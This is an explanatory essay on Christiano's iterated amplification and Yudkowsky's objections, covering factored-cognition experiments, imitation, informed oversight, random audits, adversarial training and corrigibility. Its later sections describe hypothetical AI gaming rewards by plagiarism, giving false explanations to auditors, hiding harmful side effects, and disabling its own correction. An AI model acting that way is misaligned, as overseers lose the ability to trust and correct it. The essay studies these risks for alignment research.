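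A hand-written program played the human helper. It chose the sub-questions and combined the answers, and a second network learned to imitate it so that the researchers would not have to run the program too often. At first the main model answered at random, so its help was worthless, and the helper could correctly answer only the questions it could settle by looking something up. Once the model learned to answer those, the helper could answer slightly harder ones, which the model learned in turn, and so on up to the hardest.

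The model learned to solve all five puzzles with modestly more training steps than an ordinary learner that had seen the correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while the ordinary learner needed tens of millions of examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) adds that assembling the answers by hand from single steps would have taken exponentially more effort. The trained model could find its own shortcut instead of copying the tree of questions.

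These results answer a crude version of the Go objection, since the model improved without feedback on whether it had solved a puzzle. But the helper always got the right answer when it looked up a basic fact, so the training was still tied to the truth. The puzzle of finding the shortest route through a network shows how much these lookups can help. The helper gets a first stop from the model, compares it with an alternative, which may be a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever one the model rates as closer to the destination. The model is evaluating its own outputs, much like Yudkowsky's recurrent network, but it presumably still improves because the helper can check which points are connected. In Christiano's actual proposal, a person's judgment has to replace those lookups.

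Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. They left a convincing demonstration to later work, which they argued would probably succeed. They pointed out that the collaboration does not have to be efficient, because a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one agent still gives the next model something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers to protect or rivalries with each other. A person comparing two designs for a transit system could have copies estimate the cost, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly, and then weigh the answers.

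If every round adds 10% to ability and training loses nothing, twenty-five rounds multiply ability almost elevenfold. If the gain instead halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no number of rounds can improve ability by more than about 21%. Yudkowsky's recurrent network follows the second pattern. An experiment on five puzzles with known solutions could not show whether real problems contain the kind of obstruction Christiano had planned to look for.

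### Ought's trials with people

Learning about real problems required experiments with people in the tree, which the non-profit Ought set out to run. Ought used the term "factored cognition" for the question of under what conditions a group can accomplish a complex cognitive task if each member has only minimal context. The May 2018 talk *Factored Cognition* mentions that Christiano sat on Ought's board. Owain Evans, another board member, later explained that the trials used human participants and no machine learning, and were meant to show whether amplification and related methods were viable.

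Ought's *Factored Cognition* page lists relay programming among its projects. Programmers took turns at a mathematical puzzle like those on the website Project Euler, each working for about ten minutes before passing the work to a stranger. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody who did not understand the full problem could write that test in ten minutes. Participants used other rounds to clean up the notes and work out what to do next, and a reader had the impression that some problems could not be solved within a ten-minute "lifespan".

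Both sides would have predicted a success like the prime-number case. Almost any competent programmer can write a primality test once the group knows it needs one. But someone first had to realise that the puzzle needed a fast test, and understanding the problem helps with that step.

In a later trial, Ought built short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible. Ought (2020) reports that people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true from false. Combined judgments of the supporting steps, one or two levels below the main claim, did better than this baseline across a range of settings. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned about limits in its method.

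That is evidence for factored cognition, because the group did better than guessing even though no participant had the information needed to judge the claim. But the task was very different from the Hessian-free example, because whoever wrote the argument had already found the evidence and arranged it in steps, which the participants only had to check. Christiano's later work on obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate because every step looks acceptable, suggests that even this kind of checking may be less reliable than it seemed.

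A defender of amplification argued that small trials could not refute it. He did not expect a few dozen people who had never read a textbook to solve its hardest exercises, and he did not think Ought expected this either, since it had talked from early on about much larger trees and about automating the splitting. He also thought Ought had looked for tasks whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than tasks whose failure would refute the idea. This is a fair defence of Ought, but it also means that even if every trial failed, a sceptic could not claim that the question was closed. Christiano's offer to settle the matter by experiment was therefore harder to carry out than it sounds.

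### Summarising a book without reading it

In 2021, an OpenAI team that Christiano helped to manage tried a more natural task, training versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The models could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and each judgment of a summary would have cost more than fifty times as much if people had been paid to read the whole book first.

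A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one was left. Even books of several hundred thousand words needed at most three levels of splitting. The researchers trained the model first to imitate summaries written by people, then to produce the kind people preferred when they compared pairs of its attempts. At the higher levels, people judged a summary against the shorter summaries beneath it, so they could supervise the work quickly without having read the book. The researchers also showed the model as many earlier summaries as would fit, to give it some idea of the story so far.

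The summaries were sensible, and about 5% of them matched the quality of human ones, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best summary from the model trained only by imitation stops in the middle of his political career to introduce a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, and then moves on to Middle East policy. The model trained on people's preferences did better, but its best summary begins with the 2008 election victory and omits his childhood and marriage, which take up much of the human version.

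Laura may well be the most memorable person on her page. Whoever summarises that page has no reason to leave her out, and whoever works at the next level sees only that an earlier summary mentioned her. One would expect short-sighted workers to fail this way, but the failure does not prove that short-sightedness was the cause. GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards and might have written poor summaries even if it could have read the whole book. The model also did not have to decide how to divide the task, because the program did that by length, and Wu and colleagues left open how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

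### Wentworth's case against factoring problems

By 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought it was a mistake to wait for decisive experiments. In what he accepted was a one-sided rant, he argued that there is already plenty of evidence on whether people can divide up hard problems. Companies, governments and research groups try it every day, and studying their record takes far less effort than running a new trial. He saw no good reason why HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would avoid the problems of existing institutions.

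He accepted that some work divides well, such as production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But aligning AI by splitting problems requires splitting *all* the sub-problems, and one that nobody can split is enough to spoil the result.

The best part of the argument concerns what economists call credit assignment, or working out which piece of the work deserves the praise or blame for the outcome. If a bridge design has a fatal flaw, the person at the top of the tree has to find which of thousands of answers caused it, even though she did not understand most of them. Wentworth said that the start-ups he had worked at had plenty of coordination problems, even with only about twenty people who shared a goal and were not trying to exploit the rules.

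Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH himself but thought Wentworth was too confident. Most economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that their members want different things. Copies of one person presumably want the same thing, and a tree with unlimited free labour can have as many coordinators as it needs. Dai asked why that would not be enough. Another commenter answered with a story from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another to be honest about the risks they took, but still spent hours every week negotiating rules. Then they put a price on risk, one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped. Despite their goodwill, they had lacked information about what each activity was worth to the others.

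Companies are weak evidence for either side. Christiano and colleagues cited human organisations in 2018 as support for amplification, because they often far outperform any individual, and one of Wentworth's critics made the same point about successful start-ups. But a company's engineers remember last year's failures, and some of them understand most of the product, so companies tell us little about an organisation that replaces its entire staff every evening. If anything, they count against the one-day limit, since they work hard to keep the people who know how everything fits together.

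### A million steps without an error

Language models later gave researchers a ready supply of short-lived workers. In an early trial, EleutherAI, an open research group, asked GPT-3 to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either in one go or one operation at a time. Splitting the problem into single operations raised accuracy from 15% to 66% with one level of nesting, and from about 2% to 17% with three. The relative gain was larger on the harder problems, but most answers to those were still wrong, because a single mistake ruins the result.

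Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way round this for one kind of task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests in 2025 had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

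Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a new call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next call. For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often occurred when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

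Suppose that each reply is right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer wins once it is *k* votes ahead, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The following table assumes that one reply in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed for replies of normal length.

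| Lead needed to win | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (the first reply counts) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

In the actual run, the system made every move correctly. The required voting lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so even a task this long needs few extra votes per move, provided that each call handles a single move. If each call has to produce many moves, two calls rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the computation required rises exponentially. The errors did not have to be perfectly independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the system still got it right.

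The result removes one common doubt about large trees, that small errors must accumulate until the answer is worthless. It doesn't address the Hessian-free example, because each call only reads a position, applies a strategy that somebody else supplied and passes the new position on. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of a dog operating a Turing machine, and he never doubted that such an arrangement could compute things. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. They chose it to study how reliably models can follow a plan, and they distinguish this "execution" from the "insights" that produce the plan.

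Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models split up the problem too. In a preliminary version, some calls propose ways to divide a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the rest solve the smallest pieces. This version gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. But schoolchildren learn how to split up a long multiplication, and models have read many explanations of it. The researchers leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computing to find.

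### Following a plan and finding one

In nearly all of these experiments, someone outside the group supplied the difficult idea. A program split the five puzzles and cut up the novels, an author arranged the arguments about film reviews, and the prompt included the method for moving the disks. The relay programmers had to find their own plan, and they seem to have struggled most when a puzzle needed an idea that took more than ten minutes to work out. More recent experiments with teams of AI agents mostly fit this pattern. Shen and colleagues' teams met the business goals of a consulting job better than single agents did, but a consultant's proposal already has familiar parts, such as a market analysis and financial projections.

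So the evidence favours Christiano on tasks where the procedure is known, but it hardly tests Yudkowsky's example. A direct test would take workers who lack some concept, give each of them too little time to learn everything the concept depends on, and see whether the group arrives at it anyway. Language models are poor subjects for such a test because they have already read about Hessian-free optimization. Researchers would need a problem whose solution is absent from the training data, and would have to keep each call too short to solve it alone.

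Progress in AI mathematics is no evidence that a crowd of limited agents could solve a problem none of them understands. By September 2026, single models could solve research-level problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, which is far beyond what Christiano thought machine learning could do in 2018. But the benchmark tests whether a model can reach the answer, and doesn't limit how much of the problem it may consider at once. These models also learned their mathematics from an enormous body of text and can follow a long argument from beginning to end, unlike an agent that starts the day knowing only arithmetic.

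If one model can find the proof, nobody needs a million short-lived workers to discover it. The useful question is then whether people with limited time can check the work of something that understands the subject better than they do. Christiano always wanted amplification to provide that kind of oversight. The closest experiment here is Ought's small trial with film reviews, in which people who each saw one step of an argument did better than chance.

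## Imitating humans, and harms that training cannot check for

Yudkowsky's first two objections were about the team of copies, and his third was about the copies themselves. It began with the part of Christiano's idea that he liked best. A machine that imitates a good person exactly will do what she would do, so it is as well-intentioned as she is. That is not true of a machine trained to win her approval. Yudkowsky named Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, as reasonably aligned people. He said he would be pretty much okay with somebody giving them the keys to the universe, because he expected them to hand the keys back later.

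### The Rubik's Cube solver

To explain why exact imitation would be valuable, Yudkowsky described what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. She can score candidates automatically by running them on scrambled cubes and counting their moves, then use reinforcement learning to search for a program with a high score. But the program she finds might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals, and this would not change its score.

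Here X is solving the cube and Y is the hidden transmission. The developer wants a program optimized only for X, but she only knows how to score programs on X. She could put a radio receiver next to the computer to catch this particular Y, but that would not catch any Y she hasn't thought of.

Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable but would take time. A careless team can plug in the score for X and start training, while a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. He found it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to the development of a safe system, and a careless rival could finish in that time.

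Christiano described the problem slightly differently. He said that reinforcement learning optimizes the agent only for X but can produce an agent that also pursues Y, and that such an agent chooses its actions with both in mind. His version makes the problem look more manageable, because if harmful side effects come from an agent that is aiming at them, an overseer can look for that aim without needing a list of every possible side effect.

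Perfect imitation would avoid the problem. If the careful person would not hide a transmitter in her program, a perfect copy of her would not either. Christiano agreed, but did not think perfect imitation was plausible.

### How exact is exact enough?

An imperfect copy may still be safe, depending on what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky considered a copy of Christiano that differed only in having an IQ five points lower. He thought that developers who knew for certain that this was the only difference would have a pretty good guarantee against hidden transmitters.

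Other measures of closeness are much less reassuring. A copy's outputs might be numerically close to the person's, but changing a few characters can put a security hole in a long program. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if something clever chose the changes. A copy might instead pass a Turing test, so that a human judge cannot tell it from the person. Passing gives no protection against any Y that a human judge cannot detect, and Yudkowsky thought these included a great many lethal ones.

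He also argued that exact imitation is generally harder than superior ability. It is harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar could not tell them apart than to build one that beats him. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator, but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a machine that passed a strict Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human. A machine that imitated people perfectly would need to be able to learn systems equivalent to a whole human brain, and he could not see how such a machine would be anything less than a superintelligence.

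This gave him a dilemma. If the method needs perfect imitation, its developers need a superintelligence before they can begin, and other people could probably build something dangerous well before then. The developers would also have to seal off their superintelligence, which would not yet be aligned, so strictly that it could not even choose which questions to ask the people it was learning from. If they already had a safe way to direct such a system to imitate people, they would have solved most of the alignment problem by other means.

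If the method uses imperfect imitation, it may lose the protection that made imitation attractive. Yudkowsky did not think a more modest target would help much. He thought a machine that could imitate people with an IQ of 90 for a day, faithfully enough that the copies stayed kind inside a vast bureaucracy, could already do powerful engineering and hide things from its developers. In later rounds it would also have to imitate whole teams of such copies.

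Christiano accepted that exact imitation is harder, and he chose imperfect imitation. The important question was therefore how much protection imperfect imitation would still give, and Yudkowsky said it was not obvious to him how quickly that protection would be lost. Neither had much evidence to test his guesses against in 2018, before large language models trained on human writing made imitation a practical matter.

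### Fourteen million days of human thought

Yudkowsky remembered Christiano suggesting a way to get faithful imitation of humans from machines that nobody could trust. Developers would train a million predictors, different enough from one another that at least one would have no goal other than predicting people correctly. Whenever the predictors disagreed enough, the developers would pause the system, ask a real human, and drop the predictors that had predicted badly. Running a million predictors instead of one makes the system a million times slower.

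Yudkowsky also estimated how many humans the developers would have to ask. In the version that MIRI published, he imagines a bureaucracy that sends about a quadrillion messages. A dishonest predictor can corrupt the result by tampering with a billion of them, each time giving a message of its own choosing a one-in-a-million chance of being sent. This plants an average of about a thousand false messages each time the bureaucracy runs.

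The dishonest predictor has to take that millionth of probability from somewhere. If an honest predictor gives the human's real message a probability of *p*, the dishonest one gives it only 0.999999*p*. Every time the developers check a targeted message against a real human, the odds that the suspect is the honest one shrink by that factor. After *n* checks, they have shrunk by

(999,999/1,000,000)^*n* ≈ e^(−*n*/1,000,000),

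where e is about 2.718. Each check takes one person a day.

| Checks against a human | Evidence against the dishonest predictor | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1 | 2,700 years |
| 7 million | about 1,100 to 1 | 19,000 years |
| 14 million | about 1.2 million to 1 | 38,000 years |

Seven million checks would be enough for odds of 1,000 to 1 against a single suspect. But with a million predictors, some can earn undeserved trust through lucky bets. Suppose each bets on ten coin flips, with their bets spread over all 1,024 possible results. About a thousand of the million will be right every time, which makes them look a thousand times more trustworthy than they are. To offset this and still reach 1,000 to 1, the developers need evidence of a million to one, which takes 14 million checks. Yudkowsky suspected that they would need this many for every bad predictor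 they wanted to remove.

Yudkowsky also saw an obstacle to finding out where the predictors disagree. The developers would have to compare the probabilities that each predictor gives to every message a human might write. There are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, even using only letters and spaces. No real computer could check them all, though he allowed that he might be missing a mathematical trick.

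Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, so the number would not rise into the millions just because a predictor cheated very rarely. He did not set out the assumptions or a proof, and said only that the problem was tricky and that "we are good at tricky math problems". Yudkowsky had considered generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from the real thing. At first he objected that the developers would need a discriminator they could trust, but five minutes later he gave some ground, adding a note that he might see how to make this work with fewer samples after all.

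He could not see how any of this would work with *imperfect* imitations, and the arithmetic supports him. An honest but imperfect predictor might put one per cent of its probability on things the human would never write, while the dishonest one puts only a millionth there. The honest predictor would then lose credibility about ten thousand times as fast, so the test would reject it long before the dishonest one. Christiano thought they could probably solve this too. In his experience, problems of this kind turned out to be either impossible or far easier than most of alignment.

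Yudkowsky's estimate was a fair objection to large ensembles, but it mattered less to Christiano by the time he replied, because he had given up on that approach. He had once listed it as one of three possible ways to train a reliable system, and he knew of techniques that might reduce the computation needed, such as representing the million predictors implicitly inside a single model. But he had become quite pessimistic about ensembles, even with these techniques, partly because a million predictors would not be enough.

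### What would have interested Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky also listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. He let D stand for the amount of imperfection that a scheme tolerates. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of a team made up of D-imitations. He wanted all of the following to be true:

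- Developers can build AI that is able to learn both D-imitations and DD-imitations before somebody else's unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds of copy reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
- A team of D-imitations is intelligent enough to perform a "pivotal act", something big enough to end the danger from other AI projects. The good intentions of its members govern what the team does, and this stays true when a model copies the team.
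- Developers can either trust one very powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or get faithful imitation out of many AIs that they mostly cannot trust.

He doubted that anyone could meet the last condition. If developers can trust one powerful AI to do as they ask, he wondered why they would not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they have to use many untrustworthy ones, the scheme must work without impossible tables, without a discriminator they have no reason to trust, and with very few human samples. He thought that finding even a hundred people trustworthy enough to take part was a huge demand. The slowdown would also have to be closer to 20-fold than a millionfold, since he did not believe that a careful project could get a millionfold lead over its competitors.

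A scheme that needed millions of participants would also need a government able to run it well, and Yudkowsky did not believe such governments existed. He worried that this point would make his argument look political when his main objections were technical. Christiano agreed that the disagreement was almost entirely technical. He thought a millionfold slowdown would rule the scheme out, but needing a million people would not. He considered even a tenfold slowdown nearly hopeless, which made him stricter about speed than Yudkowsky.

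Yudkowsky concluded that amplification could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. He argued that a project would never start if it waited for enough computing power and human samples, would fail if it used weak AIs to imitate humans, and would kill everybody if it used an unaligned superintelligence to imitate them.

The second condition shows that the two men had different requirements for the copies. Yudkowsky wanted them to keep a person's goodness, while Christiano had the weaker requirement that they do no harmful optimization. He expected his imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", and he hoped to ensure that a much less intelligent copy would be no less aligned. The dilemma about exact and inexact copies matters only if safety comes from the copies' resemblance to a person, and Christiano meant to get most of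 the safety by other means.

### Informed oversight

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls it a common misconception that the agenda works only by repeatedly copying an assistant's team. Imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance that the model is aligned comes from a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the amplified team helps set the rewards and questions the model about its reasoning.

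Christiano did not think even a perfect copy of himself would be a good enough judge. When a commenter suggested that his moral reasoning might be all the world needed, he answered that moral reasoning was not the hard part, since the judge also has to work out, for example, whether humans really understand and control their situation. He did not think it wise to use powerful optimization to produce results that merely *look* great to someone at his own level.

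His answer to the X-and-only-X problem combined informed oversight with techniques for worst-case performance. In informed oversight, a smarter agent understands a weaker agent's thinking well enough to recognise when the weaker one has chosen an action for its harmful side effects. The worst-case techniques are meant to find situations in which a model might behave disastrously, or to show that none exist. He considered both problems hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them. His approach needed solutions to both, and he told Yudkowsky that if anyone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

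Each new model is much weaker than the amplified team that trains and oversees it, so the team should be able to follow any plan the model makes.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains, though, that being smarter than an agent is not enough to oversee it. In its formal version of the problem, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A by giving it a reward B(*y*) for its action *y*. B wants the reward to lead A to do its best to maximise U(*y*), the action's real value to B. This works if B(*y*) is an "efficient" estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict B's mistakes. From A's point of view, maximising the reward is then the same as maximising the real value.

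Plagiarism is a simple case in which the estimate is not efficient. B asks A for an original essay and gives it access to a large library. B may be a much better critic than A, but has time to check only a few of the books. If A copies from one of the books, it knows which one and B does not, so A can predict that B's score will be too high.

Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to know everything the agent knows about how good an action is. Seeing the same data would not be enough, because the overseer of an agent that has learned to defend a computer network can read the same logs and still miss a pattern that the agent recognises as an attack. The overseer could protect itself by rewarding only actions whose benefits it can foresee. But the agent would then have no incentive to use the rest of what it had learned, and the system would fall behind unaligned competitors.

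The overseer only needs to know which facts the model has learned, not everything that happens inside it. One way to find out might be for the agent to share its weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, with a second network that explains the agent's actions, so that the explainer could draw on the agent's knowledge. If this worked, it would solve the problem of the Rubik's Cube program, since an overseer that knew what the program's author knew would know about the transmitter. Christiano admitted it was "very non-obvious" how to guarantee that an overseer had picked up everything the agent had learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later made a gap of this kind its main problem.

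### Random audits and their weak point

Having the amplified team question a model about every decision would take far too many resources, so the FAQ proposes random audits. The model must explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. Occasionally, without warning, the team examines an explanation thoroughly and punishes the model very severely if it finds anything subversive.

The FAQ refers to a proposal by William Saunders for the arithmetic behind this. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, makes the punishment inversely proportional to the chance of catching the offence, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If cheating gains the agent *g* points when it succeeds, and the overseer catches it with probability *p*, then cheating loses points on average once the penalty is larger than

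*g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the library in the plagiarism example has 10,000 books and the overseer checks ten at random, it will catch an essay copied from a single book once in a thousand times. If successful copying is worth one point more than honest work, a penalty of more than 999 points makes copying worse than honest work on average.

This requires the agent to understand how the rewards work. An agent that learns only from its own experience could copy 300 essays and still have a 74% chance of never having been penalised. Until it was penalised, its training would reward it for copying. Developers could show it examples of plagiarism together with the penalties, but it might learn to avoid only the methods in those examples, and developers most want to prevent the methods nobody has thought of.

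Saunders found other unwanted effects. An agent trying to avoid accidental copying may write about an obscure blog post when an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful, because the library holds so many books on Shakespeare that it might repeat one unknowingly. The agent also has an incentive to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Adjusting the rewards to the exact chance of detection would help, but that chance is hard to work out.

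The most serious weakness is that a penalty of any size has no effect if the overseer has no chance of recognising the offence (*p* = 0). The FAQ concedes that the model's explanations are not guaranteed to match how it reached its decision. It argues that honesty is probably the easiest way to earn a high reward, since a false explanation has to survive detailed questioning, just as a company's false accounts have to add up. But it says that how much companies falsify their accounts depends on how thoroughly and how often they are audited.

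So audits make oversight less work, but they don't give auditors the insight they need. Getting a comprehensible description of whatever a model is thinking was still a major open problem, and according to the FAQ, Christiano was working on it more than on any other part of the agenda. It remains difficult. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists better oversight among the leading candidates for training agents on tasks that people find hard to supervise, and predicts that it will face new challenges when those agents do alignment research.

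### Unfamiliar situations

Even an overseer that understood everything could only judge what a model did during training, so Christiano's worry about robustness remained. He thought this problem was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built by ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

He narrowed the task by setting aside failures that came only from incompetence. He called a failure "benign" if a robot flails about in an unfamiliar situation, and "malign" if it keeps acting competently towards the wrong goal. He did not think it was possible or necessary to rule out every benign failure. In February 2018 he described three approaches to preventing malign failures, and he expected all of them to work much better with an overseer smarter than the model.

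In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and the developers train the model on what the adversary finds. However long the adversary searches, it will probably miss some. Christiano imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. The thirtieth would then take 34 years and the fortieth about 35,000 years, but the world is much larger than any training run, so the model may encounter the fortieth anyway. He hoped to make the search easier, for example by letting the adversary change some of the model's internal calculations as well as its inputs.

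Verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are extremely hard for any model complicated enough to be interesting, and they require a precise definition of "bad behaviour". Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. A commenter objected that a proof might require running this model far more often than training does, which would take a lot of computation. Christiano thought the extra computation might be small if the property being verified was easy to satisfy and the task took up nearly all of the model's capacity.

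Transparency means looking inside the model to see what it is thinking. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans always solve whatever they are given. If they could read minds, they might find that the humans only do it because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. He had some hope of detecting this in neural networks, because training makes a model intelligent only by rewarding its behaviour on the training data. Any intelligence behind a malign failure must therefore already be in use on that data, where an overseer can study it.

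He warned developers not to respond by training the bad thoughts away. After many rounds of this, they might be left with only the failures they could not understand. He thought a team with shaky methods that saw even one potentially catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Other researchers continued this work. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* came out of research Christiano supervised at OpenAI. It adopts his standard that a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the first approach on a language model that writes stories. A second model, the classifier, had to filter out any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers built a tool to help people find injuries that the classifier missed, then trained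 the classifier on those examples.

Yudkowsky had doubted in 2018 that such work would succeed in time. He complained that Christiano often reasoned as if training for X produces X, when it produces something that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles". Image classifiers already had them, since some pictures that look normal to a person make a classifier give an absurd answer. He did not expect that, by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. But he supported the attempt, and said that Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on the problem, should get a billion dollars if he could use it productively.

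## Corrigibility, recursion and the inspection of reasoning steps

Yudkowsky made these remarks about squiggles in July 2018, two months after MIRI published his memo, in the comments on Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. He said he did not want to argue at length until he knew how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ, but he still made a long argument, partly by guessing Christiano's answers and responding to them. He expected Christiano to reply that his actual idea was different. Christiano did object to several of the guesses, but he also accepted more of the criticism than one might expect.

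They had argued mostly about teams and copies in May, but now the dispute was over whether training can produce an AI that accepts correction, and whether such an AI can pass that trait on to a more capable successor.

### Squiggles and the margin around catastrophe

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "squiggles" (odd behaviour on ordinary-looking inputs) in any model with roughly human abilities, and he did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also expected an AI doing difficult work to run into them. A plan that achieves a hard goal is unusual compared with a random plan, so a system that searches for good plans keeps producing cases unlike its training data. A squiggle that grew large enough might be a "daemon", a part of the model that pursues its own aims.

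He called the clean-up "Project Chaos and Software Despair" and thought Christiano was allowing about six months for it. He said that in a world where six months was enough, generative adversarial networks would have pretty much worked the first time and become very stable within six months of their invention. Christiano replied that they *had* worked the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says he had one running the same night he thought of the idea over drinks. Christiano agreed that the networks are still unstable, but said he would be fine with alignment going about as well as they had. He could accept a lot of tinkering, as long as it did not grow in proportion to the cost of the AI project and people could do it while scaling up the AI.

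His main answer to the squiggles was to keep training. He agreed that a model trained only on normal inputs would have no reason to do well on the strange ones that a powerful search produces, so he wanted to train it on those as they came up. When the inputs changed and the model made mistakes, the developers would train it on those mistakes until they became rare.

That works for tolerable mistakes, but not if the model's one rare failure is deciding to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. Christiano hoped to avoid such failures by having the model keep a wide margin from anything irreversible. For example, an AI that manages an archive may occasionally misplace a folder, but nobody needs to specify the perfect filing system to keep it from burning the building down. He hoped that a model could do its task and keep this margin without being much larger, and that developers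 could actually train for it. He complained that Yudkowsky was not engaging with this hope.

Another commenter did engage with it, and wrote down what such training would aim for. Let π be the AI's policy, *o* what it observes and *a* what it does. The training then maximises

*V*(π) = average of *f*(*o*, *a*) − maximum over *o* of *c*(*o*, π(*o*)),

where *f* scores single actions and *c* measures how catastrophic the policy's response to an observation would be. The first term rewards good work on average, and the second penalises the worst case. The commenter objected that the value of real work is often not an average over separate actions. Suppose a model types each character of a program correctly 99.9% of the time. Its average score is excellent, but only 37% of its thousand-character programs will contain no error. And if people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear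 war, many small bad decisions that all lean the same way can add up to the catastrophe, so one cannot treat avoiding it as a separate, bounded job.

Christiano said his schemes tend to leave such problems to the overseer, who can score an action by its expected effect on the whole task. An unaligned competitor would face many of the same difficulties. He claimed only that the margin would prevent the failures he counted as failures of alignment, not every disaster. This position is consistent, but it gives the overseer much more to understand.

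### Why corrigibility might correct itself

The wide margin is more plausible if the model helps to maintain it. Christiano thought a corrigible model would, and had explained why in *Corrigibility* (2017).

He wanted to solve a problem that also arises in long chains of command. If you ask an assistant to make sure things are going as planned, and she asks her assistant, and so on, the hundredth assistant will probably have a very distorted idea of what you wanted. An agent with slightly wrong values makes this worse, because it prefers to build successors that share its own values, including the mistake. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's values. Even if it knows these values only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

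If each round of training adds one unit of error and nothing corrects it, the error after a hundred rounds is 100. If each model instead removes half of the error it inherited before the next unit is added, the error never rises above 2, however many rounds there are. This limit assumes that the model still tends to correct its errors, and an error large enough to destroy that tendency would stop the halving. Christiano compared an AI without this tendency to somebody on a balance beam, who falls at the first wrong step, and a corrigible AI to somebody walking along the bottom of a ravine. He called the range of starting points from which the process improves a "broad basin of attraction".

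Christiano also thought corrigibility would be easy to learn, since even a crude understanding of people is enough to tell that they don't want to be deceived. Yudkowsky had suggested that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano answered that judging whether a proposed action misleads somebody is objectively simpler than inventing a clever deception, so a model that can invent one should also be able to make that judgment. Such judgments also improve as models become more capable, and developers can test them long before anything dangerous exists.

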